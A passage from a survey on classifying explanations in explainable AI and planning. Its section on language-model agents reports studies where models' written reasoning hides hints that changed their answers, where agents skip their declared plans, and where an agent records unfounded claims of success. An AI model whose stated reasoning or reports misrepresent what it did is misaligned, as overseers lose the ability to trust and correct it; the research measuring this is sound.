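The practical lists of criteria also differ. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) compares several and includes plausibility, the requirement that an explanation fit human expectations. Other authors divide plausibility into agreement with what the user already knows, similarity to an expert's reasons, and clarity. A nurse who expects the lift to be running would find "The lift is out of service" implausible by the first criterion, although the purpose of the explanation is to correct that expectation. Speith reports that Miller's review of the social sciences found that explanations should not contain probabilities. By that standard, telling a dispatcher that about 10 per cent of simulated journeys arrive late is a poor explanation, even if the dispatcher needs exactly that figure.

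However, researchers can classify explanations without first settling which ones work. Nunes and Jannach did so for explanations from 217 studies, which they classified by purpose, content and format.

The reply still leaves a taxonomy without a rule for what to include. A nurse can't use a certificate of unsolvability, even though it is correct, and may be satisfied by a comforting falsehood. The simplest rule is to include anything that a system offers as an explanation, then record separately whether it is true and whether its audience understood it. With this rule, the disagreement about quality doesn't prevent a taxonomy in principle. It does make the taxonomy less useful, because its categories can't help a designer choose between explanations if nobody agrees on how to compare them.

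### Separate vocabularies

Researchers in planning, reinforcement learning and robotics developed their terms largely independently, and some of the terms now conflict. No one has the authority to impose a common vocabulary, so the conflicts persist.

Using several terms for one concept causes less confusion than using one term for several concepts. Speith found taxonomies that use the terms "feature-oriented methods", "feature relevance explanation" and "feature importance methods", which any competent reader can see are related. "Explanation by simplification" is more confusing, because it refers to building a simpler stand-in for a model, but a reader could easily think it means simplifying the model itself. Terms such as "contrastive", which authors define in incompatible ways, cause the most confusion, because a glossary can match synonyms but can't show which meaning an author intended.

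Speith partly excuses the confusion, arguing that interest in explainable AI revived only recently and that the field has grown too fast for uniformity. The excuse is weaker for planning and expert systems, where researchers have been classifying explanations since the 1970s.

At Dagstuhl, the research communities produced a first sketch of a shared taxonomy, which suggests that they can understand one another. The obstacle therefore comes from the circumstances in which they work, though it may last. Researchers who adopt another field's terms help everyone else but probably gain little themselves, and their own colleagues may find their papers harder to read.

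### Agents without an explicit model

The fifth argument is that AI systems change faster than anyone can classify their explanations. Agents built on language models are the main example. In such an agent, the model typically writes down some reasoning, chooses an action such as a web search, reads the result and repeats these steps.

Fox and colleagues based explainable planning on models that people can inspect separately from the planner. If the hospital replaced its planner with a language-model agent, people might have only written instructions and a neural network to inspect, with no table of actions. The agent might write "The lift is out of service, so I will fetch the card", but that sentence may not describe what produced the action. The old categories would then have no reliable model or reasoning to refer to.

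#### How far to believe the written reasoning

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions. The reasoning must determine the answer, include everything in the instructions that affects the answer, and be necessary, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer. If the agent would fetch the card no matter what it wrote about the lift, its reasoning fails the last condition.

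In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with public weights by adding hints, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a certain answer, to 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did so in 39.7 per cent of cases for the worst model and 89.9 per cent for the best. An earlier test by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

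These percentages depend on how researchers score the reasoning. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so a nurse who read only the answer would usually miss them.

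Planning also differs from answering a multiple-choice question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and a long plan probably requires more reasoning than a choice between four answers. But the paper also cites evidence of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

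#### Declared plans and actual behaviour

A declared plan can be a poor guide to an agent's behaviour even if the agent meant to follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write a plan and then act with the plan in view, but nothing forced them to follow it. On three of four benchmarks, agents carried out the declared steps in order in only 12 to 45 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. (The abstract gives 22 to 45 per cent, which leaves out the lowest results.) Agents followed longer plans less often; in simulated household tasks, the share fell from 37–50 per cent for plans of four or five steps to 5–21 per cent for plans of six or seven.

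The test was strict, since an agent would fail it for sensibly skipping an unnecessary step. It was also imprecise. Two people who judged 100 of the runs agreed only modestly (kappa 0.35), and the automatic checker's agreement with them was about the same. Still, the gap is too large for a declared plan to serve as an account of what such an agent did.

#### Looking inside the network

If the text is unreliable, the explanation might come from the network itself. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a web agent that ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. In 32.6 per cent of its 2,071 actions, the agent tried to use buttons or search boxes that weren't on the page.

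A simple classifier that read the network's internal activity could often detect the mistake before the agent had written a word. Given one invented and one valid action, it would rank them correctly about 80 per cent of the time. Shifting the activity in the direction the classifier had found corrected 85 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones, but much of this effect disappeared when the prompt listed the possible actions slightly differently. Adjusting the parts of the network that seemed responsible corrected at most 8.9 per cent of the invented actions. Aghzal and colleagues could therefore predict and often prevent the error, but explain it only in part.

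#### Which categories still apply

The categories of audience and question don't depend on how the system works. However an agent is built, a nurse can ask it "Why not the lift?", and a programmer will want a different kind of answer from the one the nurse wants.

Counterfactual explanations also still work if someone can rerun the agent. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to change the user's request and replay the run with the same random numbers. These are the same kind that Tsirtsis and colleagues use, but the language model's are on record because the system generated them, so only the environment's have to be inferred. *Position* (2026) uses counterfactuals to test the agent's written reasoning, by changing whatever the agent wrote was decisive. If the hospital agent writes that it avoided the lift because the lift was out of service, the staff can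 tell it that the lift is running and see whether its choice changes.

Such tests are harder on live websites. Aghzal and colleagues tried to turn valid actions into invented ones by removing the chosen action from the list. This worked in only 38 per cent of cases, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare.

Algorithm-based explanation also still applies, although the work on the web agent shows how incomplete it can be. Plan-based explanation depends on the software around the model. Oota and colleagues also built programs that make an agent follow the structure of its plan, and with these programs the plan does describe the order of the agent's work.

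Most model-based categories need an explicit model. The old categories fit the tool of Fouilhé and colleagues because its language models only handle the conversation. If a language model does the planning itself, nobody can compute a minimal conflict until someone writes down the goals and constraints.

For these agents, a taxonomy must also distinguish between what an agent wrote, what the log shows it did, and what happened inside the network, and most of the planning schemes don't. *From Features to Actions* calls written reasoning "necessary but insufficient" and recommends linking each stated intention to the action and result that followed. In its tests, standard methods for ranking input features gave stable results on a classification task. They couldn't identify which rule an agent had broken in a particular failed run, but checks of the log could.

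*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* turns the distinction into a procedure. For each requirement, such as "the parcel is at the ward", the procedure records whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as met, whether the agent's own notes support this, and whether an outside observation does. Four of the eight possible combinations count as mismatches. For example, it is a mismatch if the agent leaves for the laboratory with no evidence that the parcel was delivered. But if the agent has wrongly noted that the parcel arrived, the procedure labels its behaviour "self grounded" and doesn't count a mismatch. People reading the explanation would have to notice that the only evidence was the agent's own note.

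A faceted classification can accommodate all this by adding a scale for the source of the evidence. New systems will keep requiring such additions, but the need for revision does not make a taxonomy impossible. This obstacle also arises from circumstance, although some existing categories will stay empty for agents with no explicit model.

### Whether one taxonomy is needed

A more radical response is that the field doesn't need a single taxonomy. It draws support from explanatory pluralism, the view in philosophy of science that one event can have several good explanations. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) applies pluralism to AI, citing the view that rival explanations can each be valuable, one because it reveals an event's causes and another because it connects the event with others that look similar but have different causes. For example, "The lift is out of service" gives a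 cause of the robot's choice this morning, while "The robot takes the lowest-cost route available" connects that choice with the one it made on the day the ramp was closed.

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that no single answer is guaranteed to explain a decision to everyone. It contrasts this view with that of the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who accepts several explanations of an event only if there is an account of how they are related.

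Pluralism about explanations isn't an argument against a single taxonomy, however. Both statements about the robot fit into the same faceted classification, the first as local and the second as global. A taxonomy could even help supply the account of relations that Kim asks for.

A better argument is that people need different categories for different purposes. A programmer wants categories that indicate what to compute, while someone designing a screen for nurses wants categories that indicate what people will understand. Speith takes this view and thinks the field is too broad and complex for a single useful taxonomy. Categories based on how a method works suit people developing new methods, while categories based on its results suit people choosing a method for an application. Putting everything into one taxonomy doesn't solve the problem, because readers lose the overview. Speith's example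 is Sokol and Flach's list of more than 30 dimensions.

#### Speith's three remedies

Speith nevertheless proposes a combined taxonomy, with a database and a decision tree. It starts from the dimensions most authors share, such as whether a method explains one decision or the whole system, and adds separate dimensions for how the method works, what it produces and how it presents the result. Many of the dimensions allow several answers, so LIME can count as both a simpler model and a ranking of features. Speith also suggests that others might add fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the system did. That dimension would be essential for language-model agents.

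The database would hold as many classified methods as possible and let people search and sort them by any dimension. Its main benefit for explainable planning would be that researchers need to reread the old papers only once. An entry could record that a paper's "contrastive" method compares two plans, and later surveys could rely on that entry.

The decision tree would lead people to a suitable method through a series of questions. Speith expects different trees for different fields, and the same method could appear at several end points. A tree for the hospital might begin like this:

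1. Is there a plan? If not, look for a minimal conflict or an excuse.
2. If there is, does the person have a false belief about the problem? If so, correct it.
3. Has the person suggested an alternative? If so, add it as a constraint and compare the plans.
4. If not, explain what the step is for.

The tree fixes choices that a taxonomy can leave open. For example, it checks for false beliefs before alternatives, but a nurse may need help with both.

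These remedies still require agreement. The database needs common definitions for its dimensions, and people can't follow the tree unless they understand "false belief" and "alternative" in the same way. Speith's position is therefore less pluralist than it first appears. Different readers can have different views of the material, as long as those views use the same definitions.

#### The costs of going without

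Speith worries mainly about newcomers, who get a partial picture if they read one taxonomy and have to work out which differences are real if they read several. This particularly affects psychologists, lawyers and others from outside computer science, whose help the field needs with problems such as discrimination and responsibility. Speith warns that the confusion may delay the social benefits of explainable AI.

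Baier and colleagues worry more that ideas don't pass between subfields, though they grant that the separation has driven progress within each one. A taxonomy might not be the solution, since a reinforcement learning researcher could learn about model reconciliation by reading one survey of explainable planning.

Nobody seems to have measured either drawback. A third is that, because the definitions conflict, researchers can't simply combine the published results to find out whether contrastive explanations help people more than causal links do.
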